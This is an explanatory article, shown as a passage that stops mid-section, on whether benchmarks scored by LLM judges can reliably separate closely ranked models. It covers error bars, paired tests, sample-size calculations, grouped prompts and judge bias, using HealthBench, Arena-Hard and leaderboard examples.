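# Can benchmarks scored by AI judges tell close models apart?

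## How an AI judge produces a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. When each prompt has a single right answer, as in a multiple-choice exam, a short program can apply the rule. Such a program can't tell whether medical advice is sound or a travel article reads well, and people who can are slow and expensive. Developers therefore give much of this work to a large language model (LLM), called the judge, which scores or compares other models' answers. This practice is known as LLM-as-a-judge, and developers publish the resulting scores when they release a new model.

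A typical example is OpenAI's May 2026 release of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for everyday use in ChatGPT. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it, reports a score of 51.4 out of 100 on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations graded by an AI judge. The previous production model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scores 49.6. OpenAI presented the 1.8-point difference as an improvement.

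Both figures include a correction for answer length. Without it, the scores are 50.9 and 47.9, a gap of 3.0 points. The correction also reverses the order of GPT-5.5 Instant and the older GPT-5.2 Instant, which is ahead on the raw scores (51.5 against 50.9) but behind on the corrected ones (50.6 against 51.4). OpenAI gave no margin of error for any of these numbers, although it ran a significance test on safety results in the same document.

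A lead of this size could reflect a real difference between the models, or it could come from chance or the judge's biases. To tell which, readers need to know how the judge produces the score.

### From an answer to a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which set out the method systematically, includes an example. A user asked two early models what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave "increasing the money supply" three times in slightly different words, while Vicuna-13B wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

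In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one example, GPT-4 was given a conversation with both answers, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B, and wrote a short assessment that faulted Assistant A's answer for repetition and preferred Assistant B's.

GPT-4 also described Vicuna's answer as "relevant and accurate", although Vicuna had written that Federal Reserve purchases may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans. Bond buying normally lowers them. Preferring Vicuna's answer was still reasonable because the other answer was nearly empty. But a pairwise verdict records only which answer won, so the score doesn't reflect errors in the winning answer.

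In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and rates it, either on a scale such as 1 to 10 or against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. A rubric for the bond question might require that the answer contain three examples and get the direction of interest rates right. Vicuna's answer would meet the first criterion but not the second.

Each format has drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing every model with every other soon becomes impractical. Pointwise ratings avoid this, but they may miss subtle differences between answers, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge is replaced. To limit the number of comparisons, many pairwise benchmarks compare each new model with one fixed baseline. Because a judge may favour whichever answer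 comes first, designers also show each pair in both orders or randomise the order.

### From verdicts to a score

In pointwise scoring, if the judge gives an answer 11 of a rubric's 20 points, the prompt scores 55%. The benchmark score is the average over all prompts. For HealthBench, OpenAI then applies its length correction. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, longer answers lose 2.99 points for every additional 500 characters, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. GPT-5.3 Instant's answers averaged 1,724 characters and gained about 1.7 points, while GPT-5.5 Instant's averaged 1,922 and gained about 0.5.

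The benchmark first turns pairwise verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, with each tie counting as half a win. A model that wins 240 of 500 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 220 has a win rate of (240 + 20) / 500, or 52%.

A win rate only has meaning relative to a particular opponent. When many models play many different opponents, analysts convert the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is

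P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal Elo ratings imply a 50% win rate. A lead of 10 points implies 51.4%, a lead of 100 points 64%, and a lead of 400 points 91%. The 52% win rate above corresponds to a lead of about 14 points. With a lead of 10 or 15 points, the judge would prefer the other model's answer almost half the time, even though the lead can look solid on a leaderboard.

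Benchmark operators usually fit all the ratings at once, whereas chess federations update them game by game. The operators use a statistical model called Bradley–Terry, and software finds the ratings that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so the operator has to set one rating by hand. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers, does this for GDPval-AA, a benchmark of 220 professional tasks for which models produce documents, spreadsheets and other files. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm currently sets one DeepSeek model at 1600 and rates every other model relative to it. Its fitting method also accounts for the quality of the judges' verdicts, so the standard Bradley–Terry formula converts its ratings into win rates only approximately.

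### The main judged benchmarks

Four judged benchmarks recur in the research on close scores.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 two-turn questions | Rates each answer from 1 to 10 | Mean rating |
| AlpacaEval 2 (2024) | 805 single-turn prompts | Compares each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 version | Win rate, with or without a length correction |
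| Arena-Hard (2024) | 500 single-turn prompts | Compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 version, in both orders | Win rate against that baseline |
| HealthBench (2025) | 5,000 multi-turn conversations | Checks each answer against a rubric | Mean rubric score |

Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. For one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then, in the second turn, rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A.

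Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard with an automated process for finding harder prompts, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics, had a language model score each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge states its preference on a five-point scale, so a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It sees each pair of answers in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 judgments.

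HealthBench is much larger. A language model generated most of its conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench. The user in each conversation is either a member of the public or a health professional. The rubric criteria fall under five headings, including accuracy. Two subsets have separate scores: HealthBench Hard, with 1,000 difficult examples, and HealthBench Consensus, with 3,671 examples and 34 criteria that several physicians validated.

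All four are still in use in 2026, though MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are used mainly in research. Ayyagari (2026) chose these three for a study of judge reliability, *Pinned and Still Unstable*, because they are common in published work on post-training, the tuning of a model after its initial training. MT-Bench now leaves little room for one model to beat another, since ratings averaged 9.58 out of 10 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Artificial Analysis did not include any of the three in its list of evaluations in November 2026.

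That list included HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 prompts for clinical use. OpenAI also still relies on HealthBench. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) presents both benchmarks, which have physician-written rubrics, as measures of the company's progress, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from late October 2026, has a HealthBench section.

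### Chance error and bias

If HealthBench had used a different 5,000 conversations of the same kind, GPT-5.5 Instant would have scored slightly more or slightly less than 51.4, even though the model was the same. The standard error measures this variation. It is the typical distance between a measured score and the average score over endless repetitions of the test with new prompts. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

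A 95% confidence interval is a range that usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the score. If the standard error in the example were 0.6 points (an invented figure), the interval would run from about 50.2 to 52.6. Of all intervals computed this way, 95% contain the true value.

"True value" here means the long-run average score from the same judge with the same instructions, which can differ from what a panel of doctors would conclude about the same answers.

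Statisticians split the error of a score into two parts accordingly. Variance is the part that changes from one repetition to the next, and averaging shrinks it. Bias is the part that stays the same in every repetition, and averaging leaves it untouched. The two add up in a simple way:

expected squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose a judge always scores one model a point too high, and the standard error with 500 prompts is 2 points. The variance is then 4 and the squared bias is 1, for a mean squared error of 5. With 50,000 prompts, the variance falls to 0.04 and the mean squared error to 1.04, nearly all of it from bias. The confidence interval is now very narrow, but it is centred about a point too high.

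A judge's bias changes the gap between two models' scores only if it affects one model more than the other. Overrating both by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged, but favoring one model's style shifts it. A one-point shift is enough to account for more than half of the lead that OpenAI announced.

### Where error enters

Error can first enter through the choice of prompts. Arena-Hard contains two prompts from each of its 250 topics, and another draw from the same topics might have put a different model slightly ahead.

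The model then answers the prompts. Its answers vary from one attempt to another because models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Artificial Analysis runs most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, at a temperature of 0.6. It collects one answer to each of HealthBench's 5,000 prompts but four to each of the 525 in HealthBench Professional, where a single odd answer would affect the score more.

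The judge is a language model too, and its verdicts also vary, even when researchers fix its version and set its temperature to zero. Many had assumed that these settings would prevent the variation. Ayyagari tested four judges under those conditions on Google's cloud platform, and they reversed some verdicts when they saw identical answers again. The likely causes are the hardware and how cloud services process many requests together, though he did not isolate them.

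Adding prompts reduces the chance error from all three sources: the sample of prompts, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. Repeating the run on the same prompts reduces only the error from the answers and verdicts.

Judges also have consistent preferences, which neither remedy corrects. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues described judges that favoured the answer shown first or the longer answer, and they suspected but could not establish that some favoured their own writing. Length shows how hard it is to tell whether such a preference is a mistake. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench were about 200 characters longer than its predecessor's, and correcting for this removed 1.2 points of the 3.0-point raw gap. OpenAI reasoned that a long answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric without being more useful to the reader, but acknowledged that extra length can also carry valuable information.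 To the extent that it does, the correction removes points that the model deserved.

The last source is the choice of the judge and its instructions. Ayyagari found that average scores on MT-Bench moved by about 2 points on the ten-point scale depending on which judge he used. Instructions can matter as much. In a small test from 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions. It accepted a wrong answer 14 times in 20 with the standard instructions, and 3 times in 20 when the instructions included a reference solution. Today's judges are far better at mathematics, but scores produced with different setups still may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, are not directly comparable with those of the benchmark's creator, Surge AI, because the two organisations use different judges and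 feed the documents to the models differently.

Researchers disagree about which of these errors matters most when two models are close. Some think that enough prompts and the right statistical test will separate a real lead from noise. Others think judged benchmarks already rank models well enough for practical purposes, since their rankings largely match those from human votes. Critics of single-judge benchmarks reply that each judge favours some models over others, which limits the precision of a comparison however many prompts are used. The strictest view is that only human labels on at least a sample of the answers can confirm a small gap, because the judge's verdicts alone don't show how often it is wrong.

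## The view that small gaps are a matter of sample size

A benchmark run is an experiment, and other sciences have long had methods for telling real differences from chance ones. Supporters of this view think the trouble with close scores is mostly that AI developers don't use these methods. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that the necessary tools already exist.

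In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) adapted those tools to language models. He begins with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark and 2.7 points on a multilingual one. Only Galleon's lead is larger than chance would easily produce, even though Dreadnought looks like the better model from the scores alone. This is because the mathematics benchmark has 5,000 questions, while the coding benchmark has 164 and the multilingual one has 250 distinct questions, each in ten languages.

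### The standard error of a score

Miller treats the prompts in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts. This is the "question universe" of Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a short guide to the paper from Miller's employer. The goal is to estimate the model's average score over that whole population. The standard error of the estimate is

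SE = √(Var(s) / n)

where n is the number of prompts and Var(s) is the variance of the individual prompt scores. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve even if the individual scores do not. About 95% of the time, it therefore falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true average. For pass/fail scores with a pass rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p). A model that passes half of 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.25 / 500), or 2.24 points, and a 95% margin of 4.4 points.

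The same formula works for win rates. The earlier example of a 52% win rate, from 500 comparisons with 40 ties, has a margin of about 4.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 47.8% to 56.2%. That win rate equals a lead of 14 Elo points, and the interval runs from 15 Elo points behind to 43 ahead.

*New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the exact questions only has to allow for randomness in the model's answers, so it is narrower than one that also allows for which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the population. A developer who announces that a new model is better at answering health questions is making a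 claim about the population, so the wider interval applies.

### Prompts that come in groups

The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent draw. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for instance by asking several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get most of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

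SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts i and j that belong to the same group, and s̄ is the average score. If scores within a group rise and fall together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 with the clustered one.

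A rougher rule, useful for planning, is that grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how large it can be on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The simple 95% intervals were about as wide in the second case as in the first, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

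The effect of grouping varies across judged benchmarks. Arena-Hard has two prompts per topic, so grouping can at most double the variance, which would raise the standard error by 41%. MT-Bench produces two ratings from each of its 80 conversations, and counting them as 160 independent scores would understate the error in the same way.

### Two models on the same prompts

Much of the variation in scores arises because some prompts are harder than others. When two models answer the same prompts, the hard ones tend to pull both scores down. Subtracting the scores prompt by prompt removes this shared part:

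Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which is the correlation between the two models' scores multiplied by their standard deviations. An unpaired comparison leaves this term out.

Suppose two models each pass about half of 500 prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. That correlation is in the middle of the 0.3 to 0.7 range Anthropic found for frontier models on popular benchmarks in 2024. Each model's scores have a variance of 0.25. Without pairing, the variance of the difference is 0.5 per prompt, the standard error is √(0.5 / 500) = 3.16 points and the 95% margin is 6.2 points. Pairing the scores by prompt subtracts 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 from the variance, which reduces the standard error to 2.24 points and the margin to 4.4 points.

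With pass/fail scores, the paired test is McNemar's test, which counts the prompts that only one of the two models passes. There are about 125 of these in the example. A split of 74 to 51 is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that the 95% interval excludes zero, but a split of 73 to 52 is not.

A paired test requires both models' scores on every prompt. Readers who have only the two averages must use the wider, unpaired margin of error or guess the correlation between the models' scores.

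### How many prompts a gap needs

A benchmark with a margin of 4.4 points will not reliably detect a true gap of 4.4 points. Chance would push the measured gap below the margin about half the time. The probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of prompts they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B) / δ²

where δ is the gap they want to detect. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. In the example, a 5-point gap needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 784 prompts. Because δ is squared, a 1-point gap needs 25 times as many, about 19,600.

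The required number of prompts also depends heavily on the correlation between the models' results. The table gives that number for pass rates near 50%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power.

| Comparison | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1,568 | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| Paired, correlation 0.3 | 1,098 | 6,860 | 27,440 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 784 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
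| Paired, correlation 0.7 | 470 | 2,940 | 11,760 |
| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 157 | 980 | 3,920 |

Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable difference for a benchmark of a given size. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same test and power, it is 6.3 points for 500 prompts (the size of Arena-Hard), 4.9 points for 805 (AlpacaEval 2) and 2.0 points for 5,000 (HealthBench). These three benchmarks don't use plain pass/fail scores, so the figures are only a guide. An average over many rubric criteria usually varies less than a pass/fail score, so the minimum for HealthBench is probably somewhat below 2.0 points.

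Miller calculates how many questions a benchmark needs to detect a 3-point gap. He assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He gets 969, and concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. But he uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference in scores when his assumptions give 1/12, so the correct answer is about 727. For pass/fail scores, however, even 1,000 questions are too few, because detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 2,180.

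Researchers had raised the problem before anyone used language models as judges. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined GLUE, then a leading set of language benchmarks. On one of its tasks, which had 1,725 test examples, they estimated that two models would have to differ by at least 1.6 points for a significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Papers that claimed a new record on that task reported an average gain of 0.6 points.

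They also warned that a small test exaggerates the gaps it does detect. If one model in the 500-prompt example is truly 1 point better, the paired test will find a significant difference only about 7% of the time. When it does, the measured gap must be at least 4.4 points, more than four times the real one, and about one time in nine the weaker model will be ahead. A significant result from a small benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if developers publish only their successes.

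### Several answers to each prompt

New prompts take a lot of work to write, but a model can answer the old ones again. Miller splits each score into the model's average on that prompt and a random part that changes from answer to answer. If the model answers every prompt K times, averaging the scores divides the variance of the random part by K but doesn't change the variance that comes from the choice of prompts.

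How much it helps to sample several answers per prompt depends on the relative size of the two parts of the variance. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts. The random part then makes up two-thirds of the variance, and sampling K answers per prompt multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/K) / 3. Two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

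In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared every pair of models on real benchmarks, using millions of scores on individual questions. He separated "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from the models' varying answers. Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model gave about 1,000 answers per problem, and the standard error from prediction noise was typically more than twice that from data noise.

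Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so pairing removes most of the data noise but leaves the randomness of the answers. Averaging several answers to each question then removes much of that randomness. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, the 164-question coding benchmark that Miller also used. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the smallest significant gap is about 12 points with one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing or averaging alone reduces it to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

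If the 500-prompt example had the same balance of noise as MATH500, ten answers per prompt would cut the paired margin from 4.4 to about 2.3 points. Detecting a 1-point gap with 80% power would then take about 5,500 prompts instead of 19,600, but each model would have to produce 55,000 answers instead of 19,600, and the judge would have to score them all. For a fixed number of answers, using new prompts reduces the margin more than repeating old ones, so repetition makes sense mainly when prompts are scarce.

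Wang also found that when each model answers once, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p) / n). For two models with equal pass rates, a correlation of 0.5 makes the two standard errors exactly equal. A reader can therefore estimate the paired margin from only the average score, p, and the number of questions, n, at least on benchmarks like those he studied.

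Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce variance, because the variance may move elsewhere. Suppose a model answers one true/false question correctly with a probability of 0.6 and another with a probability of 0.4. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Its answers to each question no longer vary, but its scores differ more from question to question. Wang observed the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

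All of Wang's data came from benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect. He notes that the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ on other types of benchmark, which would include most judged ones.

### Bootstrap and sandwich intervals

Some benchmark scores, such as AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate and Elo ratings, are not simple averages, so the standard error formula doesn't apply to them directly. Analysts often use the bootstrap instead. From a benchmark of 500 prompts, a computer draws 500 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, the analyst draws each prompt with both models' scores on it and recalculates the gap each time.

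For a simple average, bootstrapping takes extra work and gives nearly the same result. Wang showed that the bootstrap, the paired formula and a count of wins and losses closely agree on large benchmarks. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated.

If prompts come in groups, the computer has to draw whole groups, which works only when there are many of them. With ten templates on GSM-Symbolic, Qiu found that 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects, the figure fell to 53% when the tasks came from only two of the projects. He got better results by estimating the correlation within groups from earlier evaluations and widening the simple interval accordingly.

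Elo ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a single number captures each model's strength, so the difference between two ratings determines how often each model wins. Real results don't fit this exactly, since a model may do well against most opponents but badly against a particular rival. The textbook standard errors for the ratings are valid only if the assumption holds.

The sandwich estimator doesn't need it to hold. In matrix form, the variance of the ratings is

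V = H⁻¹ M H⁻¹

H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the ratings move away from their best values. M, the middle term of the sandwich formula, measures how widely individual results scatter around the model's predictions. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, H and M are equal and the formula reduces to the textbook one. Otherwise, M includes the extra scatter.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper behind the voting website, compared sandwich and bootstrap intervals in simulations. The site's operators chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of synthetic benchmarks for AI judges, also uses sandwich standard errors and groups repeated results from the same pairing.

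A sandwich interval describes the uncertainty in a rating, but the rating may still misstate how two particular models would fare against each other. Wang raises a related objection to leaderboards that measure every model against one fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard do. Two nearly identical models that both differ greatly from the baseline will each have a wide error bar, because their results against it vary a lot from prompt to prompt. But the two models' results vary together, so the gap between them is much more certain than the error bars suggest. The operator needs to subtract the two models' scores prompt by prompt, because comparing error bars by eye would hide a real difference.

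### Benchmarks with few prompts

The central limit theorem guarantees a bell curve only for large samples. To test small ones, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true pass rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. The standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

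The standard interval also fails when a model passes or fails every question. If a model passes all 20 questions on a small benchmark, the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single pass rate. The Wilson interval includes every true pass rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely, which here gives a range from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that all pass rates are equally plausible and then updating on the results, which gives almost the same range.

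For comparisons between two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that estimates the correlation along with the pass rates. They also recommend a Bayesian model for grouped questions, where even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. They decline to set a minimum sample size for the standard methods because it depends on the benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their papers' titles suggest, because both accept the standard formula for benchmarks with thousands of prompts.

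Arawjo has since run broader simulations for benchmarks of 15 to 100 prompts. He also favours the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. For paired pass/fail comparisons, he found that the Bonett–Price interval, a 2012 adjustment of the standard formula, was more dependable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method and much faster to compute. He strongly advises against the bootstrap for benchmarks this small. On paired pass/fail data, no version of it reached its stated 95% coverage, even with 100 prompts.

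MT-Bench is the only one of the main judged benchmarks that is this small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, which is enough for the standard methods to work well. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated paired pass/fail comparisons with 500 prompts and found that the paired bootstrap and several versions of McNemar's test had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%.

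### Leaderboards with many close pairs

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, he calculated N*, the number of prompts needed to detect a gap as large as the one on display with a paired test at the 5% level and 80% power. He then divided the actual number of prompts, N, by this figure:

q = N / N*

He calls q the resolution ratio. If q is below 1, the benchmark is too small to detect the gap, and he counts the pair as unresolved.

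He took five small open models and four tasks from the first leaderboard, version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved. These were all seven pairs with a gap of 2 points or less and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. The second leaderboard ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with 12,032 questions. Among the top ten models, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models were unresolved.

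A gap can be statistically significant and still count as "unresolved". An ordinary significance test requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, whereas a ratio of 1 corresponds to 2.8, so a pair with a ratio between about 0.5 and 1 falls in this category. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, were a borderline case. The gap was significant under one version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054).

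The MMLU-Pro results also show that the size of a gap alone doesn't determine how many questions are needed to detect it. The models in second and third place were 1.73 points apart, and 778 questions would have been enough to separate them. The models in fifth and sixth place were slightly further apart, at 1.88 points, but separating them would have taken 5,786 questions. The first pair's answers were much more strongly correlated (0.93, compared with 0.45 for the second pair).

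When Kotawala grouped the questions by their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, but the number of questions needed to separate them rose from 432 to 13,621 because the gap came mainly from certain subjects. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine pairs unresolved. Grouping by subject is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range that the benchmark might have covered, but it is too strict if every version of the test would have the same subjects in the same proportions. Qiu showed this with MATH500, where the simple intervals contained the true score 99% of the time once he held the mix of topics and difficulty levels fixed.

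Kotawala also identified an easy mistake in planning a benchmark. Many power calculators only handle unpaired comparisons, so a user might multiply the result by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas he examined, including the popular program G*Power, this gives half the correct number. For models with pass rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028. In the worked example above, it would give 392 instead of 784. The calculators are correct, but they give the sample size for one of two separate groups, and the variance of a difference includes both models. Kotawala doesn't claim that published evaluations have made this error.

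Testing many pairs of models on a leaderboard also makes false positives more likely. If an analyst runs 40 tests at the 5% level on models that are all equally good, about two will be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a gap must then exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96, which roughly doubles the number of prompts needed. The correction raised the number of unresolved pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 11 to 14 but left the MMLU-Pro count at four.

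Other corrections are less severe. Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it allows a few. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method or, with at least 30 prompts, the Romano–Wolf method, which uses the correlations between tests. Such correlations are common on leaderboards because all the models answer the same prompts.

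None of these corrections covers a leaderboard that keeps growing, where someone can check the results after every update and stop once a gap looks significant. Kotawala tried a test that remains valid no matter how often the results are checked. It left 14 of the 40 pairs and five of the nine pairs unresolved.

### Verdicts as truth

Both of Kotawala's leaderboards score responses against an answer key, and he leaves judged leaderboards to future work. The main objection to this view is that its formulas treat the judge's verdict as correct.

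Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge is biased toward one model's style, which raises that model's pass rate by 2 percentage points. In the 500-prompt example, the paired test would show a significant difference about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 19,600 prompts, enough to detect a 1-point gap, it would show one almost every time, because adding prompts does not reduce the judge's bias.

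Supporters can answer that the formulas are still a minimum requirement, since a gap that chance could easily explain is not evidence of a better model, whoever scores the answers. But meeting that requirement is not enough, even when the judge usually agrees with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a five-point scale, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement between the judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a level that researchers often describe as "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to normal only when agreement exceeded 0.99. Arawjo otherwise recommends the same kinds of intervals and tests, but advises researchers never to run them on judge scores without a correction based on human labels.

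## The view that judged benchmarks already rank models well enough

People who build judged benchmarks know that individual verdicts are often wrong, but they think users mainly need a reliable ranking, for example to decide which of six versions of a model to release. Arena, the organisation behind the Chatbot Arena voting website, made this case when it introduced Arena-Hard in 2024. It said developers use benchmarks "for model selection, not ground truth certification of performance", and described a benchmark as a cheap forecast of how a model would do with human voters.

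A judge can rank two models correctly despite many wrong verdicts, because the errors partly cancel. Suppose people would prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever model they prefer. A then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, of the judge's comparisons. Its lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 6 and takes about 2.8 times as many prompts to detect, but A is still ahead. This works only if the errors don't favour either model. If the judge chose B on 30% of the prompts where people prefer A, but chose A on only 10% of the prompts where they prefer B, A would win 46% of the comparisons and the order would reverse.

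Several studies found that AI judges preserve the order of models. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) used mathematics problems, where the better model is known. All the large judges consistently picked more answers from the better model of each pair, and judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for over 90% of pairs. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reported an identical ranking in repeated samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Yorke reran a judge on the same answers. Its verdicts moved towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49, so the overall score changed by only about a point.

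### How Arena-Hard ranks models

Li and colleagues chose prompts for Arena-Hard using a seven-point score, with one point each for qualities such as domain knowledge, problem-solving and real-world application. They discarded prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five. This removed topics such as questions about past US presidents and left mostly technical problems. To check the score, they compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70B on 50 prompts at each score level. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score, so the higher-scoring prompts separated the two models more clearly.

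The baseline, an early version of GPT-4, scores 50% by definition. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt before comparing the two models' answers. If the judge strongly prefers one answer, that model gets three wins instead of the single win it gets for a slight preference, and in a tie each model gets half a win. Software fits Bradley–Terry ratings to all the comparisons and converts each rating into a win rate against the baseline.

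The published confidence intervals, which come from 100 rounds of bootstrapping, extend about 2.5 points to either side for models near 50%. That is surprisingly narrow, since 500 independent win-or-lose verdicts would give a margin of 4.4 points and 1,000 would give 3.1. Ties explain part of the difference. But Li and colleagues describe resampling comparisons rather than prompts, and each prompt supplies two comparisons of the same answers. Treating these as independent makes the intervals too narrow, and the correct ones could be up to 41% wider.

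### Separability and agreement with human rankings

Li and colleagues proposed two main measures of a benchmark's quality. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement is the average score over the pairs that human voters on Chatbot Arena clearly separate. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order as the voters, −1 if in the opposite order, and 0 if the benchmark's intervals overlap.

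They calculated both for 20 models from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of April 2024, which form 190 pairs.

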